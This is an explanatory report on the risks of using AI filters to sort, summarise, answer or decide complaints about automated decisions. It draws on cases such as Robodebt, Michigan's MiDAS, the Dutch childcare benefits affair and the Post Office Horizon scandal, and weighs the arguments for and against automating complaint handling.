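# Risks of using AI to filter complaints about AI decisions

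## How a complaint about an automated decision travels, and where AI sorts it

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or mainly on its own, using fixed rules or a trained model. Banks refuse loans this way, benefit agencies stop payments, insurers turn down claims, and online platforms close accounts. A complaint is any objection the person then raises, from a phone call to a formal appeal. A valid complaint is one that a careful, independent reviewer with the full file would uphold.

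Many organisations now use AI to handle the complaints too. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, many British financial firms are starting to use it to sort cases by type or urgency, route queries and gauge customers' mood. A complaint filter is any AI system that answers, sorts, ranks, summarises or rejects complaints before a person has read them in full. The worry is that a filter can lose complaints, which are one of the main ways the owner of a faulty decision system learns of the fault.

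In an invented case, Joan Pryce, a part-time school cook, receives a monthly benefit and rents flat 3B in a large block. The council renumbers the flats, and 3B becomes 14. The benefits agency's software compares its records with the council's address register, finds nobody called Pryce at 3B, treats the mismatch as a move that Joan failed to report, and stops her benefit. Eleven of her neighbours lose theirs in the same week, although none of the twelve has moved.

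### From the notice to the complaint form

Before a person can object to a decision, they have to know that it was made and that they may contest it, and they have to understand the reasons well enough to judge whether to try. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) drew these steps from 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. The person then needs a way to request a review. The review leads to a new decision, which they may also be able to contest.

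In Britain the law covers the first step. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that rules in effect since 5 February 2026 allow wholly automated decisions with significant effects, subject to safeguards, where the law had generally banned them before. Under the data protection regulator's draft guidance on those safeguards, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ICO, 2026), an organisation must tell the person which factors led to the decision in their own case, including any data from another body, and how to challenge it. Joan's notice falls short because it gives "change of circumstances" as the reason and leaves out the council's register, so she does not know which fact to dispute. Some people never learn that software played a part. The New South Wales Ombudsman, Paul Miller, wrote in *A New 'Machinery of Government'?* (2023) that Australian agencies had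 no general duty to disclose their use of such systems and did not seem to tell people about it routinely.

Next, Joan looks for the place to complain, where she may find a chatbot. Most new chatbots run on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which, and can therefore answer questions, summarise documents and follow written instructions. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (LGSCO) has tried a chatbot on its website. An ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints about public bodies or firms, usually after the body's or firm's own complaints process has ended. The LGSCO chatbot draws its answers from material the office has approved, and replies "I don't know" when that material doesn't contain the answer. It handled an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 conversations a month. People can still complain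 whatever the chatbot tells them, and staff review the complaint.

However, the office measures success mainly by how many enquiries the chatbot handles without an adviser, and by falls in calls to staff and in premature complaints, which people make before the council or care provider has had a chance to answer. The software deletes each chat after a month. These figures don't show whether complaints fell because people went to the right office or because they gave up.

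To lodge a complaint, a person has to fit a grievance into a form. South Australia's energy and water ombudsman uses AI to ask complainants follow-up questions and suggest clearer wording where their account is ambiguous, according to EWOSA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*. Australia's federal ombudsman, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, has software that fills in the form from a letter or email, and its *AI Transparency Statement* requires an officer to confirm each entry. Such tools can make a muddled complaint clearer, but they can also leave out an unusual detail that matters. For example, Joan writes that "they changed the numbers on the doors in June", but a form with one box for the old address and one for the new has no place for that.

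### Sorting

The agency now has Joan's complaint among thousands of other messages, and software often sorts them before staff read them. This software is usually a classifier, a program that puts each item into one of a set of categories. It typically gives the item a score, such as a probability, and applies a label if the score passes a chosen cut-off, called the threshold.

*Urgent Journal Messages*, a public record from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (October 2025), describes a simple classifier. Benefit claimants send the department about two million messages a month through an online journal, and staff want to prioritise those that suggest a risk of harm. The program searches each message for certain words and phrases, gives each a weight learned from past messages, converts the result into a probability that the message is urgent, and flags the message if that probability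 is above a threshold.

In 2024, 15.3% of the messages the program flagged were urgent (its precision), so about 85 in every hundred flags were false alarms. It flagged 79.7% of all urgent messages (its recall), so it missed about one in five. With a lower threshold, the program would miss fewer urgent messages but raise more false alarms. For a filter that looks for valid complaints instead of urgent messages, recall is called sensitivity, and it is the share of valid complaints that the filter passes on for review.

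Such figures depend on how accurately people labelled the messages. The department trained and tested its program on flags that staff had added by hand, and staff had flagged only messages containing particular key words. An urgent message in unusual words may therefore have counted as non-urgent, so the true share of urgent messages the program misses could be higher than one in five. The department limits the harm by using the flag only to set the order of work. Caseworkers still read and answer every other message, so the person whose urgent message is missed waits longer for a reply. If the system closed unflagged cases instead, a miss would end that person's case.

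Joan does not trust the website, so she sends a letter. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (November 2025) describes the tool the same department uses for letters. The tool scans about 25,000 documents a day, picks out people who may need urgent help, and gives each remaining letter one of nine labels, such as "change of address", which staff use to send it to the right team. The model treats each possible label as a statement about the letter and estimates how well the text supports it. If someone writes "I have not changed my address", "change of address" may well score highest because the letter is still about an address. Before release, the developers tested the tool on at least 15 made-up documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters. That is little testing for such varied post, though staff carried out daily checks afterwards.

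Language models can do the labelling too. The British Foreign Office runs about 30,000 emails a month through a set of AI models, according to FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* (December 2025). The emails are general correspondence rather than complaints, but the tasks are the same. The system identifies each email's subject, summarises it and predicts whether it needs a response. In testing, that prediction was right 90% of the time. The model that sorts emails into those to forward, those to answer with a standard reply and those to log as a case was right only about 60% of the time, up from 34% for its predecessor. Staff can overwrite the labels. If the supplier's content filter blocks an email as offensive or too sensitive, the system files it as offensive and leaves it for staff to check. This would matter a good deal in a complaints channel, because people whose money has stopped do not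 always write politely.

AI filters differ most in how much of the original complaint a person still reads. Labeling or ranking a complaint leaves its text intact and changes only where it goes and how long it waits. If the AI summarizes the complaint, the handler may never open the original, and if the AI answers it automatically, there may be no handler.

### The first answer and the reviews

Britain's tax authority is developing an AI agent to summarise complaints for its advisers, according to *How HMRC is building a world-class AI-driven tax system for the UK* (Wall, 2026). The article appears on the website of Microsoft, which works with the authority on the technology. Even a fair summary of a file can repeat the mistake being complained about, as "Customer disputes suspension following change of address" would in Joan's case.

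A language model may also write the reply to a complaint. DfE's *Correspondence Drafter* (December 2025) describes a pilot at England's Department for Education in which staff paste in a query, the software finds relevant passages in the department's standard briefing documents, and the model drafts a reply from them. The department expects drafting time to fall from about 30 minutes to one. Staff check every draft and can rewrite it. But standard lines are deliberately general, so a correct and courteous reply built from them could tell Joan only that claimants must report a move promptly, which she already knew.

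She asks for a review. Lyons and colleagues separate internal review, by the body that made the decision, from external review by a tribunal, court or ombudsman. For a wholly automated decision, the ICO expects the internal reviewer to be a trained person with authority to change the outcome, who looks at the data the system used and any new evidence. The organisation has a month to act on the request, or up to three months if the case is complex.

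AI is starting to be used at this stage too. In March 2026 Nevada's employment agency was about to introduce a Google tool for unemployment benefit appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The tool reviews everything from the appeal hearing, checks the law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes, which a human referee must approve. The contract calls for nine in ten rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. In trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to take in all the documents. The agency's director said both faults had been fixed. A computer scientist who examined the contract and security papers still worried that reviewers would trust the drafts too much. If the tool missed the council's letter about the new flat numbers, the referee would see no sign in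 the draft that it was missing.

If the review fails, Joan can go to an outside body, which may also use AI. The Commonwealth Ombudsman uses AI summaries to allocate complaints and identify urgent ones, but never to decide what to do about them. PHSO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026), which covers Britain's parliamentary and health ombudsman, leaves room for automated decisions at the triage stage. By this point, Joan's file may contain a form, a label and a summary about a change of address, all produced by software.

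### Three ways to lose a complaint

Misclassification means a filter puts a complaint in the wrong category. The filter labels Joan's letter "change of address", and it goes to the team that updates records, where a clerk finds nothing to update and closes the item.

Quiet deflection leaves even less evidence, because people with a complaint give up or go elsewhere without any recorded refusal. Suppose Joan had asked the agency's chatbot about her address, followed its link to the form for reporting a move, filled it in and waited for the money. The agency's figures would show one enquiry handled without an adviser, and no complaint.

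In selective escalation, some complaints, for reasons other than merit or urgency, reach a person who can change the decision. Joan's neighbour has the same problem as she does, but his letter mentions a solicitor. The software flags it as a legal risk, and a manager restores his payment within days while Joan's letter waits. Moving a claimant who is in danger to the front of the queue would be justified, because that case is urgent.

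### The two jobs of a complaint

A single complaint can correct one decision and get Joan her money back. Many complaints together can reveal that a system is faulty. If twelve people in one building lose their benefit in the same week for moves that none of them made, that suggests a fault in the data matching. The ICO similarly advises organisations that regular reversals on review may indicate a problem with the system. Miller explains that evidence from many complaints matters so much with software because an error in the code repeats at scale but may not be obvious to any one person it affects.

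The New South Wales revenue office used an automated system to take unpaid debts directly from people's bank accounts, and sometimes emptied the accounts of vulnerable people. According to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*, a series of complaints to the state ombudsman preceded the finding that the office had acted unlawfully between 2016 and 2019. That finding appeared in 2021, and the NSW Ombudsman published a second report on the debt-recovery system, *Revenue NSW*, in 2024.

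Staff and outside organisations can also raise concerns about automated decisions. Between April 2022 and July 2024, an Australian system automatically cancelled the income support of 964 jobseekers, although a 2022 law required a human decision-maker to consider each person's circumstances first, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* records a briefing by the responsible department's own staff in November 2024 and a warning from a national welfare body the following month. Both came more than two years after the first cancellations.

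A filter can interfere with the second job even when the first still gets done. DWP's letter scanner also produces reports on how many letters fall under each theme. Twelve complaints from Joan's building would appear in such a report as a small rise in letters about house moves.

There are three main positions on whether AI should handle these complaints. Some would have people handle them, so that the check on the software does not depend on more software. Others would automate the process, because a quick answer for everyone may do more good than a slow one for the few who persist. A third group would have software sort the complaints and people decide them. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether a filter repeats the errors of the system that made the original decision, whether automated handling makes people with valid complaints give up, who gets through to a person and why,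 whether human gatekeepers do any better, and whether anyone can later identify the complaints a filter wrongly rejected.

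## The case for a complaint channel that is not itself automated

The most cautious view is that people should receive, read and answer complaints about automated decisions, with no software between the complainant and someone who can correct the decision. Its supporters argue that a check is worth having only if it can catch the checked system's mistakes, and that a second automated system run by the same organisation may well miss them too. They need not believe that people judge better than machines.

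### Failing differently

Suppose benefits software wrongly stops 1,000 payments, and everyone affected complains. A filter that wrongly rejects 5% of valid complaints, whatever caused the mistake, rejects 50 of them. Now suppose 300 of the mistakes happened because councils had renumbered flats, as in the invented case of Joan Pryce, and the filter checks each complaint against the same address register as the benefits software. It may then reject all 300 of those complaints as well as 5% of the other 700, for a total of 335.

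The renumbered flats are a shared blind spot, a kind of case that both the decision system and the complaint filter get wrong. An organisation that had tested its filter on complaints from before the renumbering would expect to lose 50 complaints and would have no warning of the other 285. Researchers have measured how far the errors of different AI models overlap, but the argument depends only on the possibility that the overlap is large.

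*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws on Australian administrative law for questions that designers of appeal systems should ask. One is whether a review by algorithm would produce the same decision again. It might, because according to Paul Miller, the New South Wales Ombudsman, a machine cannot doubt the correctness of its own outputs. A clerk who reads Joan's letter about the door numbers can find it odd, ring the council, and ask a colleague whether similar letters have come in, even if no procedure covers these steps.

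A human reader can also miss the errors that the machine misses. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron described this problem with software that decided on benefits such as food stamps and on who could board a plane. Hearing officers, who decide appeals against agencies, tend to presume that a computer is right, which is known as automation bias. Courts disqualify an officer who has a personal stake in a case, but not one who trusts the computer too much. Citron therefore warned that the guarantee of an impartial reviewer "may be illusory".

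Her example is from Colorado, where programmers had changed more than 900 rules while turning them into code. A sixty-year-old woman loses her flat, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Under federal law she can count as homeless, which may bring her more food stamps, but the software classifies her as not homeless. Perhaps the caseworker misunderstood the stay with her sister, or perhaps the programmers miscoded the rule. The result may even depend on a question about whether she is a "beggar", which the program includes although no federal or state policy requires it. The system keeps no record of the rules it applies, so she cannot find out which explanation is correct.

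An expert could find a fault in the code, but one appeal rarely justifies the fee. American courts decide how much procedure to grant by weighing its cost against the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy. If an expert costs $50,000 and the mistake costs each claimant $500, the fee far exceeds the loss in a single case. It is worth paying once the fault affects more than a hundred people, because programmers can correct the code for everyone at once. Citron objected that a court looking at one case counts the whole cost of exposing the fault but only a tiny fraction of the benefit.

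She wanted systems to record the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted agencies to train hearing officers about automation bias, make them explain in detail any reliance on the computer, and test the software on invented cases before launch and whenever policy changed. These proposals imply that staffing a complaint channel with people is not enough. A clerk who sees only "change of address" on a screen adds little independence, because an independent check requires evidence from outside the system and time to examine it.

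### Who runs the filter

Under an old legal principle, nobody should judge their own case. An organisation that runs both the decision system and the filter chooses the categories, sets the threshold and defines what counts as resolved. It also has to spend staff time on each complaint that gets through, pay any refund and sometimes admit a wider fault. A manager with a backlog of 10,000 complaints could raise the threshold and shrink the backlog the same afternoon, without refusing anybody. With human staff, the manager would have to tell them to let fewer complaints through, and they could object or report the instruction to an ombudsman.

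The case for a channel that is not automated is partly a case for legal rights that an organisation cannot adjust to suit its workload. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, noted that recent American proposals for regulating AI dealt mainly with whole systems, and often with what should happen before a system makes any decisions. They argued that individuals should also have a right to contest a decision, as they do in the European Union. The law may define such a right through precise rules or a general standard, and it may concentrate on procedure or also establish what the person is entitled to. American law on disputed credit card charges, for example, sets deadlines for the card company's reply and stops it from collecting the disputed sum in the meantime. A right to contest supports the claim to a proper hearing more directly than it supports a ban on filters, because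 it does not by itself forbid an automated first step.

The remaining worry is that an automated channel will turn complaints away without formally refusing them, which leaves people with no letter of refusal to take to an ombudsman. In March 2026 the chief operating officer of Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service warned that rigid or automated systems at financial firms "might unintentionally filter out complex cases or miss signs of vulnerability". A busy firm would find the complex cases slowest to handle, and vulnerable people are the least able to try again.

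The warning describes a possibility and includes no count of cases. The same article reports that complaints about firms' use of AI remain low. That could mean the filters work well, or that people who never got past them did not know that AI was involved or that they could go to the ombudsman. Because the low number fits both explanations, it is not evidence of harm, and firms can't cite it as evidence of safety.

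### Whether complaints expose faults

The argument assumes that complaints reveal faulty systems if people read them. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an article on contesting government AI, argues that a challenge to a single decision can uncover systemic errors. Lyons and colleagues are more doubtful, because reviews of single decisions may miss a problem built into an algorithm, such as a bias against one group. They think an audit of the whole system may be better at finding such problems. Four public scandals allow a rough test of the assumption.

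#### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

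A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, and claim benefit only in the second half. Averaging gives A$500 a fortnight across the year, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. The student then had to disprove the figure, perhaps years later, since the scheme reached back to 2010. If the student failed, the department demanded repayment. It also added a 10% "recovery fee", according to Kyrou (2024), *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the judge who headed the tribunal that heard benefit appeals. Before the scheme, officers examined the files with the largest mismatches and often asked the person and the employer for more information.

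In-house lawyers had advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. By the end of 2016, critics were publicly saying that it was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with law and policy, and the department restarted it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had already found that this official did not mention the 2014 advice when the department met the Ombudsman, and later helped to pass it on with a false explanation.

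Meanwhile, people were challenging their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. Between 2016 and 2022, by Kyrou's account, the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of the decisions against averaging, ruling that averaged income could not prove a debt. He had put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply left two of the questions unanswered.

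The department did not appeal against any of the adverse decisions. InDaily's *Legal foundation completely missing* (2023) reports Carney's later evidence that this was unusual, because the department normally appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions but usually published second-tier ones, so an appeal would have brought the question into the open. In May 2018 officials recommended internally against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

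Claimants who won had no reason to appeal, and others could not cite rulings they had never seen. The department did not mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases. It "felt free to reject the reasoning" of such decisions, according to the Royal Commission's report, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. An appeal could therefore correct one person's debt without stopping the software from repeating the mistake on others.

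Carney took the matter to the public in April 2018 in *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), an article on the public-law blog AUSPUBLAW. He accused the government of avoiding any test of its legal argument and pointed out that first-tier rulings stayed private. The scheme still ran for well over a year. The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. By the time it ended in 2020, the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

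A 2021 Federal Court judgment said that the Commonwealth could have avoided much hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes that judgment in a study of how four agencies respond to tribunal rulings. The study found that some agencies still treated tribunal cases as a matter for their in-house lawyers, of little interest to the people who made decisions or ran the agency.

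Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new one must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems in the cases it hears. The tribunal can also compel a department to attend. Kyrou believes a tribunal with these powers would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. That may be optimistic, because a department can still resist. The month the new tribunal opened, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another group of debts using its own reading of the law, although a tribunal ruling in August had cast doubt on that reading. Unlike the disagreement over Robodebt, this one was public. The new powers also don't help people who never appeal. An inquiry by a government advisory body is examining why they don't, among other things, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Social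 security inquiry Issues Paper* of 2025.

#### Michigan, the Netherlands and the Post Office

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013 and used it to detect fraud. Much like Robodebt, it spread earnings evenly, here over the quarter for which an employer had reported them, and treated a mismatch with the claimant's weekly reports as possible fraud. It sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and could record a finding of fraud if they didn't answer in time. Penalties reached four times the disputed sum. Many people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund, after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The state's auditor general reported in 2016 that most calls to the agency went unanswered, so people had trouble telling anyone that the accusation was false.

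Lawyers at a University of Michigan clinic noticed the pattern because they saw many of these cases together. Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings later that year. When it reviewed 22,427 of them, it found that 93% were wrong.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. For a time, the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials made the final decisions and often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake such as a missing signature. A large group of parents objected in 2014, and some waited years for an answer. In 2017, the national ombudsman took up the complaints of more than 200 families and urged the authority to compensate them, but it did not do so at the time. One of the authority's own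 legal advisers reached a similar view that year in a memo, which managers set aside.

The courts did not help the parents either, because the highest administrative court upheld full repayment until October 2019. A persistent lawyer, two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL eventually exposed the affair. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

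The Post Office's Horizon software, supplied by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of British post office branches from 1999 onwards. Its faults could show shortfalls that did not exist, and the sub-postmasters who ran the branches under contract had to make up the money. They rang the helpline about these shortfalls from the early years. Staff often told them to pay, and told many that nobody else was having such trouble. Telling callers they were alone was especially harmful because it led them to blame themselves and kept them from looking for one another. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters while Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors.

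In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and others began to organise. Eventually 555 people sued. In December 2019, twenty years after the first branches received the software, the High Court ruled that its bugs could cause false shortfalls.

In each of these scandals, complainants had identified the injustice long before the organisation admitted it, so their complaints contained the evidence. But complaining to the organisation did not expose the fault. That took outsiders who could compare many cases, such as lawyers, journalists and, in Australia, tribunal members. The four cases are also a skewed sample. If an agency notices a run of odd complaints and quickly corrects the software, nobody holds a public inquiry, so the scandals can't show how often complaints succeed. Some faults may never have come to light.

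### These channels had people in them

The obvious reply is that people mostly ran the channels that failed. Horizon callers spoke to helpline staff, and Dutch officials dealt with the parents' objections. Human tribunal members heard the Robodebt appeals, and many of them got the law right, but human officials then disregarded their rulings. None of these failures depended on an AI filter, so the scandals show how much harm a blocked channel can do, but not that AI blocks complaints more often than people do. Research on front-line officials is another reason not to assume that human staff let valid complaints through.

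Software might even have helped with part of the Robodebt failure. According to The New Daily, the manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read the key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. The department had no system for picking out important rulings, and its head did not learn of the adverse ones. A current language model could search 13,000 decisions for those that rejected averaging, and the department would have had difficulty explaining away the number it found.

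But the department's lawyers did read many of the rulings, and at least one recommendation against an appeal was based on fear of publicity. Better sorting can alert officials who don't know about a fault, but it does little about those who know and prefer to keep it quiet, and they would also control the filter.

Supporters of a human channel argue that people who handle complaints can become witnesses. Carney published what he knew, the Dutch legal adviser put her objections in writing, and a former Fujitsu engineer spoke publicly about Horizon's faults. A filter keeps logs at best, and the organisation decides how long to store them and who may see them. Still, witnesses took years to change anything in these cases, and an outside auditor with a right to complete logs might find a pattern sooner than any one employee. The four scandals don't show which would be faster, because none involved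 an AI filter.

The argument for independence best supports having a reviewer with separate evidence and an outside body that the organisation cannot ignore. It gives weaker support for having a person open every message, since a clerk who relies on the same faulty record may repeat the mistake. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review, and that independent experts be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended more face-to-face help for vulnerable people and better ways for front-line staff to report problems. An agency could follow all of these recommendations and still use software to sort incoming complaints.

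## The case for using AI to handle complaints

Human staff can protect complainants only if they reach complaints in time. Supporters of using AI to answer or decide complaints argue that staff increasingly cannot. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request, lets people write complaints with almost no effort, but staff still need as long as before to read them. Software can also reply immediately and in many languages, and it may treat similar cases more consistently than a team of clerks would.

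### More complaints, and longer ones

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service recently reviewed a small sample of its cases and found that up to a third of the responses to its initial assessments appeared to be AI-written or heavily AI-assisted. Some were helpful, but others took caseworkers a good deal of time because they had to check the laws and past decisions cited, some of which did not exist. The worst came from paid representatives, some of whom sent more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision. Even so, in March 2026 the office described long AI-written complaints as "not yet a major operational issue" for the sector.

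South Africa's financial ombudsman gave a gloomier account that month. Complaints that used to take a paragraph or two now run to 150 or even 200 pages, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*, and often cite court cases that do not exist, which staff still have to look up. The firms also use AI to write their replies, so the office receives AI-generated text from both sides.

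TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported that by November 2026 British public bodies were complaining of an "AI clog". 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *The Guardian*, says that an organisation of local government lawyers estimated most complaints were ten times their former length, and that a caseworker in one MP's office estimated about half the office's emails involved AI. In a survey cited by Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn*, 61% of head teachers had noticed AI in complaints they received. These are the impressions of people who handle complaints, and they are better evidence that complaints have changed than that AI has increased their number.

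Complaint counts are harder to interpret. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received 27,625 complaints in 2025–26, a third more than the year before. In *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*, the ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, attributes the increase to the gap between what residents expect from councils and what they get, and does not mention AI. If she is right, the extra complaints are evidence of failing services, and a filter that quickly cleared them could hide the failure.

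The most dramatic figures come from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards complaints to banks, lenders and credit bureaus (companies that compile people's credit records). The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) lists about 352,400 complaints for 2019, 1,657,600 for 2023, 3,187,900 for 2024 and 6,635,400 for 2025. It links the increases to AI tools that "empower bad actors to flood the system". But complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Credit reporting accounts for 88% of the 2025 total. In a later statement, the CFPB also blamed credit-repair firms and social media influencers who encourage their followers to complain.

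At least some of the extra complaints were valid. The three largest credit bureaus reported closing 1.3 million complaints in 2024 with some non-monetary relief, such as a corrected record, and 2.1 million in 2025. These are the companies' own figures, and the CFPB found that companies had defined such relief differently. Still, an agency that treated the whole surge as spam would probably have discarded many valid complaints.

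*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the widest survey of such surges. The researchers searched 12 countries and found 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI for a rise in the number or complexity of requests. Requests had become more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Because the researchers included a case only if somebody had blamed AI, their collection can't show how common such surges are or how much of each one AI caused. They judged the strain on services so far to be moderate.

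### Delay and rationing

Suppose an office receives 10,000 complaints a month and its staff can close 8,000. The backlog grows by 2,000 a month, so after a year 24,000 people are waiting, and a new complaint takes three months to reach the front. If complaints also get longer, so that staff can close only 6,400 a month, the backlog after a year is 43,200 and the wait is nearly seven months. Joan Pryce, whose benefit stopped when the council renumbered her flat, could lose the flat before staff reach her complaint, and even a perfect decision would then come too late to save it.

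Long waits are not all due to AI. South Africa's financial ombudsman took an average of 115 days to resolve a case in 2024, well before it warned about 150-page complaints. An office's capacity can also grow. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales recently closed 29% more complaints in a year than in the year before, during a record rise in demand.

Defenders of automation also point out that organisations have always rationed their staff's attention. In *Drowning in slop*, the British policy writer Sam Freedman (2026) explains that many official processes are hard to use, often deliberately, which limits how many people use them. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* warns that when AI makes these processes easier to use, public bodies may make them harder again without much thought.

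Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded to 14 of the 84 surges with new obstacles, such as fees or blocked access. Such obstacles tend to deter poorer people and those less used to computers. In Britain, some bodies now limit the length of a complaint or insist on a fixed template. In February 2026, the CFPB added notices that people must accept before they can complain. It wanted people to dispute credit-record errors with the credit bureau first, but the notices also appear before complaints about mortgages and debt collection, according to NCLC's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, a protest by an American consumer-law group. A filter that accepts every complaint may be fairer than a fee or a form that only the most determined get past.

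Whether an AI filter is fairer than human review depends on how many people each method fails. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrongly stopped payments, a filter with a shared blind spot rejected 335 valid complaints. If an overloaded human office reached only 600 of the 1,000 before the claimants suffered lasting harm, it would fail 400, so the filter would do better. But the filter would reject every complaint about renumbered flats, and the agency might never learn of that fault. In the human office, the 400 late complaints would still be in the queue, where a clerk might eventually notice how many mentioned door numbers.

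### Speed, language and consistency

AI can read 200 pages in seconds, but this speeds up redress only if reading caused the delay. The CFPB sends many complaints on automatically, and in 2025 it forwarded 97% of those meant for companies within a day. But according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), the three big credit bureaus were taking more than 50 days on average to answer by mid-2025, and they sent some near-identical replies more than a thousand times.

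A fast answer can help even when it is wrong. Joan usually has to finish the agency's own process before an ombudsman will take her case, so an instant refusal could let her reach the ombudsman months sooner than if the agency took a long time to reply. This only helps if she recognises the answer as a refusal and knows where to go next.

One argument for using AI is consistency. Two clerks may decide the same complaint differently, while an agency can give every complaint to the same model with the same instructions. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested whether AI decisions stay the same when a complaint's writing style changes. He had AI models rewrite complaints from the CFPB's public database in 36 styles each, with instructions to keep the facts the same. Three AI systems then decided whether each version deserved money, some other remedy or nothing.

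Two versions of the same complaint, written in different styles, received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Some of the rewrites had changed a fact that mattered, but decisions still differed among those in which two other AI models found no such change. Putting every complaint into one standard style first did not make individual decisions more stable.

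Still, the three systems responded between 49 and 387 times more strongly to relevant facts, such as a documented bank error, than to style. That is encouraging, especially as two of the three were small, inexpensive models. But Priest did not give the same complaints to human staff, so his results can't show that AI is more consistent than people. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Robodebt software applied the same unlawful method of income averaging to everyone.

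### Meta's accuracy figures

In July 2026, Daniel Roberts, a spokesman for Facebook and Instagram's owner Meta, said that the company's new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations of its rules, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). The published figures don't come with a description of the test cases, a definition of a mistake or an underlying error rate, so the gain could be large or tiny in absolute terms.

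These figures are also for moderation tools, with no separate result for appeals. Accuracy on first decisions is a poor guide to accuracy on appeals. Suppose a platform bans 10,000 accounts and 200 of the bans are wrong, an error rate of 2%. If all 200 of those users appeal, along with 200 who broke the rules, half of the appeals are valid. A tool that is right about 98% of bans could do badly on these 400 cases, because they include every ban it got wrong.

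According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), the company compares its models with its most experienced reviewers and deploys a model only once it consistently outperforms current methods. In early tests, AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. It gives no accuracy figures for individual languages. All these results concern finding and removing content.

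On the same page, Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. The Next Web reports that Meta said in March it would also give AI more power over appeals, and describes users who believe no person ever looked at theirs. Both accounts could be true if AI prepares or screens appeals and a person approves the result. Meta has offered only its own word that AI improves first decisions, and it has given no figures on how well AI judges appeals.

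### Help for people who complain

AI can also help people state their case. The Financial Ombudsman Service has found that it can make a significant difference for some vulnerable people and people with neurodevelopmental conditions by helping them describe complicated experiences more clearly. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) advises agencies that a person's use of AI doesn't matter if the agency can understand the problem. If it can't, it should ask the person to explain the problem in their own words.

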